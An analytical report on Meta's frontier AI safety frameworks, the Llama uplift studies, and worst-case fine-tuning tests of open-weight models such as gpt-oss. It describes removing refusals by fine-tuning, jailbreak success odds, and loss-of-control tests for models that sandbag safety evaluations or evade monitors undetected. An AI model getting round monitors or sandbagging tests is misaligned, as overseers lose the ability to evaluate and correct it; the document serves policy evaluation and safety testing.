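The main weakness of an outcome-based threshold is that the developer has to predict the harm a model will cause before anyone has used it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why such predictions are hard. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of disaster per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little comparable history, and their models may fail in new ways or interact with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum regards outcome-based thresholds as a promising compromise because they refer to real harms without requiring an exact probability. But its biosafety brief warns that comprehensive and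 realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate.

Anterola and colleagues set out what a full prediction would involve. For each type of attack,

expected annual harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per successful attack.

The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A new model then doubles the success rate to 4% and attracts new criminals, raising the number of attempts to 1,500. The expected harm is now $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. If it had attracted no new criminals, it would have added only $100 million.

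A developer can learn something about the success rate from tests, but it cannot measure in a laboratory how many people will take up crime because the model exists, and those people account for half of the added harm here. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the expected harm with AI by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a public API and can be higher for open weights. It has the weakest evidence of any part of their model for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical threshold.

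Meta avoids this calculation by testing one essential part of each path and relying on expert judgement for the rest. This is more practical, but the experts still have to predict what attackers would do with and without the model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no company, including Meta, showed in advance that its thresholds would keep the remaining risk tolerable.

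A capability threshold also depends on a prediction about which abilities are dangerous, but the developer can make that prediction before it has a finished model and a launch date. At release, it only has to check whether the model has those abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. This seems especially suitable for open weights, because a developer that wrongly predicts no harm cannot take the model back.

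Outcome-based scenarios can also be too narrow. Jackson and colleagues argue that a focus on spectacular attacks, such as the complete takeover of a fully patched network, may distract developers from smaller improvements in ordinary criminal methods. They recommend breaking each threshold into parts that a developer can monitor separately and connect to several scenarios. They criticise yes-or-no cut-offs across the industry and would prefer probabilities that developers update as evidence arrives. But they credit Meta with one measurable element, its reference to software flaws that would take experts a month or more to find.

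### Benefits and loss of control

Meta says it will consider a model's benefits as well as its risks when the risk is below the critical level. It also says it will not release a high-risk model, so benefits cannot justify a release if the risk remains high. They can affect which mitigations Meta chooses and how it releases a moderate-risk model. For example, Meta might block only dangerous biology questions, rather than all biology questions, to keep the model useful to medical researchers.

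The framework gives no method for comparing benefits with risks. Meta explains that the two may appear gradually and at different times, that the value of scientific research is hard to quantify, and that people can disagree about how much a productivity gain matters to society even when it has been measured.

The 2025 framework also leaves out loss of control, since all six outcomes involve people misusing a model. Meta mentions deception only as a possible cause of unreliable test results, and automated AI research only as a possible way to strengthen a model's other abilities. The Center for AI Policy found the omission strange, given that experts expected AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to become a major trend.

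Meta said it wanted to concentrate on urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks", but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it never explained why the risks it excluded failed its four criteria. Loss of control could arguably meet them. Developers can simulate a model that hides its actions from a monitoring system, and the consequences of losing control of a very capable model might be irreversible. Under the 2025 thresholds, a model that deceived its operators would have been rated moderate if it gave no significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. Meta could still have objected to its release under other company policies.

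## How Meta tested and released the Llama models

Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3 before it had a safety framework, and released Llama 4 two months after publishing one. The evidence it published on catastrophic misuse improved until July 2024, when it reported two uplift studies of Llama 3.1, but it disclosed much less for Llama 4.

### Llama 2

In July 2023, a few months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Most of the safety work in Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), concerned everyday harms. Meta ran standard tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias on the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. It then trained chat versions to avoid producing hateful or harmful content, giving unqualified medical, financial or legal advice, and helping with crimes such as terrorism.

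Meta's red teamers also tested whether the models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta called the findings marginal but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the testers tried.

Meta did not filter the training data, apart from leaving out some websites full of personal information. It argued that an unfiltered base model is more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, that heavy filtering can accidentally remove some demographic groups from the data, and that the chat model then needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour. But the base models needed "significant safety tuning" before anyone deployed them. Meta left that work to deployers, and those with bad intentions had no reason to do it.

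Meta also argued that sharing the models would save the energy others would use to train similar ones. Release was easier to justify in 2023 because the models were weak by later standards. On prompts that included no coding or reasoning, human raters preferred the largest chat model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called another 31.5% a tie.

### Llama 3 and the cyber uplift study

Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 18 April 2024. In the model card, a short technical description published with the models, Meta (2024) promised to release new versions of the tuned models as it used feedback from users to improve their safety. On 23 July it released Llama 3.1, including a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta called the first frontier-level open-source model.

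Two papers from that month describe the tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the whole project, and *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on cybersecurity.

For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 employees as volunteers. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer used Hack The Box, a service for practising hacking, to attempt two simulated attacks, with an hour for each. They had only the open internet for the first attack. The second was a different challenge of similar difficulty, and they could also use the 405-billion-parameter model through a chat window. Meta counted how many phases each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining control of it, and timed each phase.

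With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, so either could easily be due to chance. No novice finished a whole challenge, with or without the model. One expert found the model good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits.

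Each volunteer served as their own control, which reduced the noise from differences in skill. But everyone did the challenge without the model first, so practice could have improved their results in the second hour. Other problems could have made the model look less useful. The second hour sometimes ran into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers let the model finish long answers so that the observers could see the complete output. One answer that Wan and colleagues reproduce took 37 seconds to generate. Nobody knows which bias was larger, and Wan and colleagues accept that the study could detect only large effects.

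RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a later experiment with separate control groups and stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It reports generally insignificant uplift for completing three whole attacks. The null result for Llama 3.1 was therefore not just a product of Meta's experimental design, although it may partly reflect how hard it is to measure success on long attacks with few participants.

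### The chemical and biological study

In the second study, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The plan had to cover acquiring, producing, weaponizing and delivering an agent, and to address restricted materials, laboratory procedures and how to avoid detection. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

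The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, read PDFs, run code and look things up in a preloaded collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This was a fairly extensive set of tools for 2024, and it makes the study more informative than a test of a chatbot without tools.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each stage of the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts compare judgements over several rounds, to reduce bias and variation. Meta combined the results into one score per plan and found no significant uplift overall. It also found none when it separately analysed the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, or the chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried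 a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

The study measured planning, so a team with a high score might still fail in a laboratory. But real attackers could work with a model for months. Meta also included no highly skilled teams, although two of the three chemical and biological outcomes in its 2025 framework involve highly skilled people.

### What the null results can exclude

In statistics, "no significant uplift" means only that the data did not clearly show a difference, though in ordinary speech it suggests that the model made little difference. If 3 of 31 people succeed at a task without a model and 6 of another 31 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but the result is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, is from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 27. The model could slightly lower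 attackers' success rate or almost quadruple it.

Meta's cyber study compared each participant's results with their own, which would usually give a narrower range than the one in this invented example. But Meta reported the averages without a confidence interval, so readers cannot tell how large an uplift would still be consistent with the data.

Meta reported that none of the 31 novices completed the challenge with the model. If the true success rate for such people were 1%, a sample of 31 would contain no successes 73% of the time. Even at a true rate of 9%, this would happen about one time in twenty. The result therefore makes it unlikely that the model turned a large share of technically educated novices into competent hackers within an hour. But the study was too small to rule out a 1% success rate, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

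The chemical and biological study is harder to interpret because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the number of teams. Meta ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to be likely to detect an effect of a given size. Meta says the sample was large enough, but not what size of effect it could detect. A study designed to find a 20-point improvement in a plan's score could easily miss a 5-point one. The separate results for each model and weapon type are based on fewer teams, so they could miss even larger effects.

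These results were also not enough to determine a model's rating under the framework Meta adopted the following year, because a study can fail to detect an important uplift.

The uplift studies also do not show what a modified model could do. Neither paper mentions giving participants a version fine-tuned for hacking or weapons work, or letting them fine-tune one. In a separate test of phishing (tricking people into compromising their security), Meta used a "helpful-only" model without safety training so that refusals would not hide its abilities, but it does not report doing this in either uplift study. If participants used the ordinary chat model, refusals may explain part of the null result, and an attacker could remove them with further training.

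A null result also becomes outdated quickly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without access to newer models on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This suggests that Meta could not safely assume the same null result for a more capable successor to Llama 3.1. The study does not show that Llama 3.1 itself was dangerous, and answering difficult biology questions is not the same as planning an attack.

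### Why Meta released Llama 3.1

Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) gave the uplift findings as its main evidence on catastrophic risk. It reported that Meta had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from the largest model in either field. It also argued that open release spreads the benefits of AI more widely, prevents a few companies from concentrating power, and leads to safer AI.

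The other cyber tests supported the same conclusion. Meta had the 70-billion-parameter model attempt simulated ransomware attacks on its own in 20 runs, and the 405-billion-parameter model in 23. The models found open ports and some weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Wan and colleagues did not try fine-tuning or more elaborate agent software, and they warn that a skilled attacker who did might get further.

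Meta also compared Llama with models that were already available. In the phishing test, human graders gave the largest Llama model 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Llama did better than GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting flaws in small practice programs, though Meta did not consider this a breakthrough. Wan and colleagues judged Llama's overall risks comparable to those of other leading models, open and closed.

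This comparison is reasonable for open models such as Alibaba's Qwen 2, which Meta also tested. It is weaker for GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI could monitor its users and withdraw the model. Still, the absolute results were modest, and the release looks defensible on the evidence Meta had if fine-tuning would not have improved those results much.

### Llama 4 and the framework

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. It also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it because it was still in training. Meta's announcement of all three models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), described data filtering, safety training and a new automated red-teaming system that imitates moderately skilled attackers over several turns of conversation. It did not mention the framework or a risk rating.

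The model card does not give a rating either. It says that experts designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and that Meta did further red teaming, but it does not report a finding. On cybersecurity, Meta identified the abilities an attacker would need and tested Llama 4 and peer models for them. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, quotes the card's conclusion that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

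The framework allowed release only at the moderate level, so the release implies that Meta rated both models moderate, if it rated them at all. Meta limited the framework to models that at least matched the most advanced ones, so it had to rate these two only if they did.

The two released models probably fell short of that level, judging by Meta's own comparisons. Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on many tests and was comparable to DeepSeek's V3 at reasoning and coding. It compared only the unreleased Behemoth with stronger models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and even then described Behemoth's performance as state-of-the-art among "non-reasoning models". But the card's cyber section closely follows the framework's method, with threat scenarios, enabling capabilities and a comparison with similar models. Meta did not say in the announcement or the card whether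 it had applied the framework in full, borrowed its method, or decided that the models were outside its scope.

### Less evidence for a more capable model

| | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Uplift study with 62 people; simulated ransomware, phishing and software exploitation | Challenges in automating attacks, exploiting flaws and automating other harmful work |
| Chemical and biological tests | Uplift study with two-person teams and an internet-only control group | Expert-designed evaluations and red teaming, without details |
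| Published results | Figures for cyber; a statement of no significant uplift for weapons | No figures |
| Conclusion | No meaningful uplift in either field | No plausible catastrophic cyber risk; none stated for weapons |

The OSAI Index, which documents the openness of AI models, found no research paper for Llama 4. Meta had said in its framework that it planned to keep sharing relevant information through model cards and research papers, but had not promised to publish test results or ratings.

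Other companies were disclosing more by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted one page on frontier risks in Meta's model card, compared with 8 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 for OpenAI's o3 and 36 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Page counts are a crude measure, but all three competitors also published quantitative results and classified their models under their own frameworks. Meta disclosed more than DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu. The institute found no dangerous-capability tests for those companies' models.

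Meta needed new evidence for Llama 4 because it was considerably more capable than Llama 3.1. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page that reproduces most of the model card, reports that Llama 4 Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 49.0%. On a coding test, Maverick scored 43.4% and the older model 27.7%. Neither benchmark measures dangerous ability, but gains this large in science and coding make the 2024 uplift studies a poor guide to the new model.

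The Llama 4 model card describes tests for catastrophic misuse in both fields but does not report their results. For this reason, Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for risk evaluation. It also found that Meta had not disclosed whether any outside organisation evaluated the model before release.

The card does not mention a human uplift study or a version fine-tuned to be dangerous, so it is unclear whether Meta tested either. Meta may have included an uplift study under "other targeted evaluations", or it may have relied on automated tests. Automated tests could have been enough if Llama 4 failed at basic steps that every attack requires, but not if it came close to succeeding. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell how close it was when Meta published the weights.

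## How Meta rewrote its thresholds in 2026

In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The change log dates it to 7 April. Meta announced it the next day, together with a risk report on its new model Muse Spark, and called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is fair for testing and disclosure. The thresholds are harder to judge, because Meta made the serious ratings easier to reach but also softened their consequences.

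### Triggers and consequences

| Clause | 2025 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: condition | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Critical: measure | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
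| High: condition | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| High: measure | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate: measure | Release | Deploy |
| Access to the model | A few experts (critical) or a core research team (high) | "Heightened access controls" at both levels |

Meta defines a model that substantially contributes to an outcome as "a material factor" in it, while a model that uniquely enables an outcome is still "an essential controlling factor". A model that raises an attack's chance of success from 30% to 60% could not be critical under the 2025 text, but it can be under version 2 if the danger already exists during development, for instance because someone might steal the weights. Meta also changed "would" to "could", which lowers the threshold slightly further.

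The high level changed less than Meta's change log suggests. Meta writes there that "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" for both upper levels, but the high level in the 2025 table already depended on significant uplift. It is unclear whether significant uplift or a substantial contribution is the more demanding test, since Meta quantifies neither. The new wording does close a gap, because a model that could carry out an attack that human experts could also carry out fitted neither upper level in 2025 and is now at least high.

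The consequences also changed less than the labels. In 2025, Meta could already release a high-risk model, despite the label "Do not release", once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Version 2 has the same condition. The main difference is that the rating now describes the model before mitigations and Meta assesses residual risk separately, so it can release a model that is still rated high.

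Meta gave up more at the critical level, where it dropped the automatic pause. In 2025 it promised to pause development while it investigated, and to resume only once it had "identified" adequate mitigations. Under version 2, Meta may continue if safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated", which is a stricter test of the safeguards themselves. But the threshold table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the explanation below it requires a reduction to moderate or lower. The table's wording would presumably give more leeway to a team under pressure to finish a model.

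Meta also replaced the 2025 limits on who may have access to a dangerous model with "heightened access controls," a phrase that sets no limit on the number of people.

### Wider scenarios and some numbers

Meta rewrote the cyber scenarios as well. The 2025 version of Cyber 1 required a fully automated break-in to a network with state-of-the-art protection. In version 2, the network needs only the security typical of its kind, and the model has to contribute substantially to the break-in. An attack on a hospital with ordinary, slightly outdated defences could therefore count. But the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The baseline for "net new" outcomes is now what people can do without general-purpose AI.

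Meta now publishes part of its threshold for Cyber 1 and 2. Testing starts with simple capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a small target to find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and requires no further cyber tests for these scenarios. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and will not deploy it until harder tests are done.

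This first screen is sensitive. If all the exercises were equally difficult and the attempts independent, a model with only a 13% chance of success per attempt would reach 75%. The harder tests are much closer to real attacks. For example, a model is high-risk if it takes over a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms, or if it produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta had no fixed pass mark in 2025, so its rating is now easier to check. The biological thresholds still depend largely on judgement.

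### Decisions and reports

In 2025, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Version 2 gives the job to two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They assign the rating, and one passage allows either of them to approve deployment, though another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. This makes clear who is responsible, but the decision isn't independent, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. The board has general oversight but no stated vote on releases. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection against retaliation, but the reports go to the same two officials as well as to Meta's internal governance staff.

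Meta also committed to publishing a preparedness report for each frontier release. The report must give the model's test results alongside those of comparable models, the mitigations, the risk rating and the reasons for deployment. Major changes to a model can require a new report. For instance, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents, and concludes that this version stays within the same risk thresholds.

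A report of this kind would have answered most of the questions that Llama 4 left open. Meta may still redact trade secrets, however, and it promises the report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Meta would also have found it harder to treat Llama 4 as out of scope under the new definition of a frontier model. A model now counts as frontier if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas, even if competitors are ahead, or if Meta used at least 10^26 calculations to train it.

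### Loss of control

Version 2 also covers loss of control, which the 2025 framework left out. Meta uses the term to mean that people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI with potentially serious effects on the world, and have no realistic way to regain that ability.

Meta treats two failures as the outcomes to prevent: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It does not try to list the disasters that might follow. It reasons that many routes to disaster involve these failures, and that staff can test for the failures now.

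The tests again have two stages. Meta first checks whether a model can do things such as:

- complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more
- change its performance on safety tests when the testers try to induce it to
- carry out a second, conflicting task without doing the main one noticeably worse.

If a model can do any of these, Meta gives it harder tests, which include checking whether it can recognise a monitoring system and get round it undetected. Meta also measures how the model tends to behave. Its example criteria look lenient, requiring at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents.

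Meta expects loss of control to be about equally likely with any type of deployment. This is doubtful for open weights, because some deployers won't monitor their copies.

Version 2 also includes nuclear and radiological risks and AI control of physical machinery, such as drone swarms, but only as subjects for investigation. They do not yet affect a model's rating.

### The rules for open weights

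The most important provisions for open-weight models are in the pages on testing and are missing from the change log. For a closed model, Meta assumes that attackers can reach it through an API and use the best available ways around its refusals. For an open-weight model, or one offered with a fine-tuning API, Meta also assumes that attackers can train it further.

Meta therefore commits to training such a model on the dangerous subject before release, to "attempt to upper bound" its abilities. It also lists training a version that never refuses as an option.

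These rules can give the same weights two different ratings. Suppose a model solves at most 60% of the simple hacking exercises in any category, but solves 80% in one category after Meta trains it on hacking. Meta would rate it moderate for a hosted service without fine-tuning, but provisionally high for an open-weight release. If the model then fails all the harder tests, its open-weight rating drops back to moderate and Meta may publish the weights.

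The reliability of the upper bound depends on how much effort Meta puts into the extra training. Version 2 sets no minimum for the data, computing power or expertise used, and a government with the weights might train the model for longer than Meta did. Meta also says it "may" test the model in combination with others, but does not commit to it. Such testing would partly address the Center for AI Policy's objection about models that help with only one step.

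When Meta opens the weights of a model it previously kept closed, it has to update the preparedness report "promptly", but not necessarily before the release. Outside experts may therefore see the full evidence only after the decision is irreversible. Meta published a model card with Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and said the full evaluation report would be available "soon".

### What refusal rates can show

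If a model is above the moderate level before mitigations, Meta wants evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. For biology, the illustrative criteria are 80% safe responses on BioTIER, or 40% under a typical set of attacks.

A model that only just met these criteria would give unsafe answers to one in five dangerous requests, or three in five under attack. If each attempt under attack had an independent 60% chance of working, someone who tried three times would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse the same question however often a user asks it, but trying repeatedly will usually improve the odds.

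A more basic problem with open weights is that a refusal rate does not measure what the model knows. The table compares two invented models on 100 dangerous questions, assuming that each model is as likely to refuse one question as another.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer correctly | 90 | 10 |
| Refusal rate | 95% | 50% |
| Correct answers with refusals in place | 4.5 | 5 |
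| Correct answers once someone removes the refusals | 90 | 10 |

Model A easily passes the 80% refusal criterion and model B fails it. The two are about equally dangerous as hosted services, but anyone who has the weights can get nine times as many correct answers from model A. Meta would probably rate model B moderate before mitigations, in which case it would not need to meet the refusal criterion. Decisions about open weights therefore have to depend on the tests of ability.

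Refusal rates still show how an unmodified copy will treat ordinary users, and many people will use unmodified copies.

Meta does not say whether its "typical" set of attacks includes retraining. If it doesn't, the 40% criterion does not cover modified copies. If retraining is included, a model would have to keep giving safe answers to 40% of the requests after someone had deliberately trained it to comply, which a model with ordinary refusal training is unlikely to do.

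The stricter reading better fits Meta's general rule that mitigations must withstand attacks realistic for the type of release. On that reading, if an open-weight candidate is still high-risk after the dangerous training and the harder tests, Meta would have to remove the ability or find safeguards that survive retraining. If it could do neither, "deploy with mitigations" would have the same effect on open weights as the old "do not release".

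### The Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework

Meta used version 2 for Muse Spark and, according to its evaluation report, for Muse Spark 1.1. When it released Muse Spark Open, it cited a different document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta says this framework covers "the most severe risks" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to a post on developing capable models responsibly for more on the framework and the special considerations of open weights.

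The text of the new framework and that post were unavailable for this comparison. The release announcement does not give the framework's date, thresholds or rules for open weights, or state whether it is a third version under a new name or a fresh start. In version 2, Meta promised to publish a justification with every update and record it in the change log.

The announcement mentions additional safety training and "strong safeguards", but it does not give Muse Spark Open's risk rating before mitigations. "Met the thresholds" could therefore mean that the model was moderate-risk even after Meta had trained it in dangerous subjects, or that it was high-risk until mitigations lowered the risk. The second possibility would be much less reassuring if those mitigations were mainly refusals.

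## Testing a model as an attacker could modify it

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train modified versions of it. The released version is often the safest, so testing it alone tends to understate the risk. The developer also needs to know how dangerous the modified versions could be.

A developer can try to find out how harmful an attacker could make its model by running a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it trains the model towards harmful ability before release and measures the result. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Thinking Machines, the American start-up founded by Mira Murati, ran a narrower one in 2026 for its Inkling models. Meta committed to similar training in April 2026 but did not say how much effort it would put in.

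### Removing refusals and adding ability

An attacker can fine-tune a model to stop refusing, or to become better at something dangerous. Removing refusals gives the attacker full use of what the model has already learned, but adds no knowledge. Training on a dangerous subject can give the model knowledge or skills it didn't have.

OpenAI's results show how much of a model's ability refusals can hide. On a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and gave the model extra biology training, it scored above the roughly 20% they estimated for an expert.

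Refusals are also easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper on gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% with little adjustment and no loss of performance on general science questions. Making a model more capable takes specialist material, expertise and more computing power. But a company that trains an open model to be better at ordinary laboratory science may unintentionally make it more useful to someone planning an attack.

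Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open releases, including Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses. This is slightly unfair to Meta, because it also ran uplift studies for Llama 3.1, but it did not report using a modified version of the model in those studies either.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025 and ran the test on the larger one, which has 117 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

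That last assumption depends more on skill than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this would cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

To imitate the attacker, the researchers trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss further, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They made one version for biology, which could search the web, and one for hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's safety framework, because the model was far from the framework's threshold for it and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap.

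OpenAI's framework calls the relevant threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

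The table shows how the version trained for biology did on OpenAI's four main tests. Tacit knowledge is know-how that scientists rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, a model has to find errors in published laboratory procedures, and in TroubleshootingBench it has to find them in unpublished ones.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
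|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

In the model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, o3 also scores highest on tacit knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

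Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The extra biology training contributed less and did not bring the model up to expert level at finding errors in procedures.

The cybersecurity training improved the model very little. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking exercises and tested it on professional-level exercises it had not seen. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and was 3 percentage points below o3's, according to OpenAI's model card. On five simulated networks, where a model has to link several steps into a complete attack, every model scored 0% without hints.

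Removing refusals could not help here, because the released model did not refuse the cyber tests. Many of its failures were also general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks, so the small effect of some extra hacking practice is unsurprising.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability of open models but would not substantially advance it. In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they describe the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

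The comparison probably exaggerates how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than other open models. The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models and mostly tested them without a browser. An attacker could fine-tune those models and give them a browser too.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its approach. OpenAI later explained that the fine-tuning took a lot of resources, so it had asked outsiders to examine the methods and results rather than repeat the work.

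METR (2025) published its account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI had first shown the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had already gone through the dangerous training. After hearing their advice, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss. METR later checked the published paper to see what had changed.

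METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 already scored above the expert level on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time, so a model that also passed ProtocolQA might count as High. OpenAI fixed a fault that had inflated ProtocolQA scores, retested all the models, and added training material closer to the test. It also described the assumed attacker more clearly and published separate results for a version with only its refusals removed.

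METR considers eight of the 17 recommendations implemented, including five of the six urgent ones, while OpenAI counts nine in total. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions for drawing out the model's full abilities, but only two of the six for additional evaluations.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning pass marks set before the test, but did not share them or the reasons for them. It also said the final judgement is holistic. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model was roughly level with o3 or below it, but not that it was below High. This is a serious weakness, because the main safety finding was that the model was below High.

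METR's review was also limited in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

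METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities, whether OpenAI's thresholds were sensible, or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumes. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested, without paying for the improvement.

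### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, would follow after testing, and they came out on 30 July. The smaller model needed its own tests because it was not weaker at everything; according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it slightly outscored Inkling on several coding tests.

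Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's safety tests. Its own staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested for ordinary misuse and for how the models responded to harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

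Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in the weapons fields and cybersecurity.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being evaluated.
- Scale AI tested for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, for example in conversations about self-harm.

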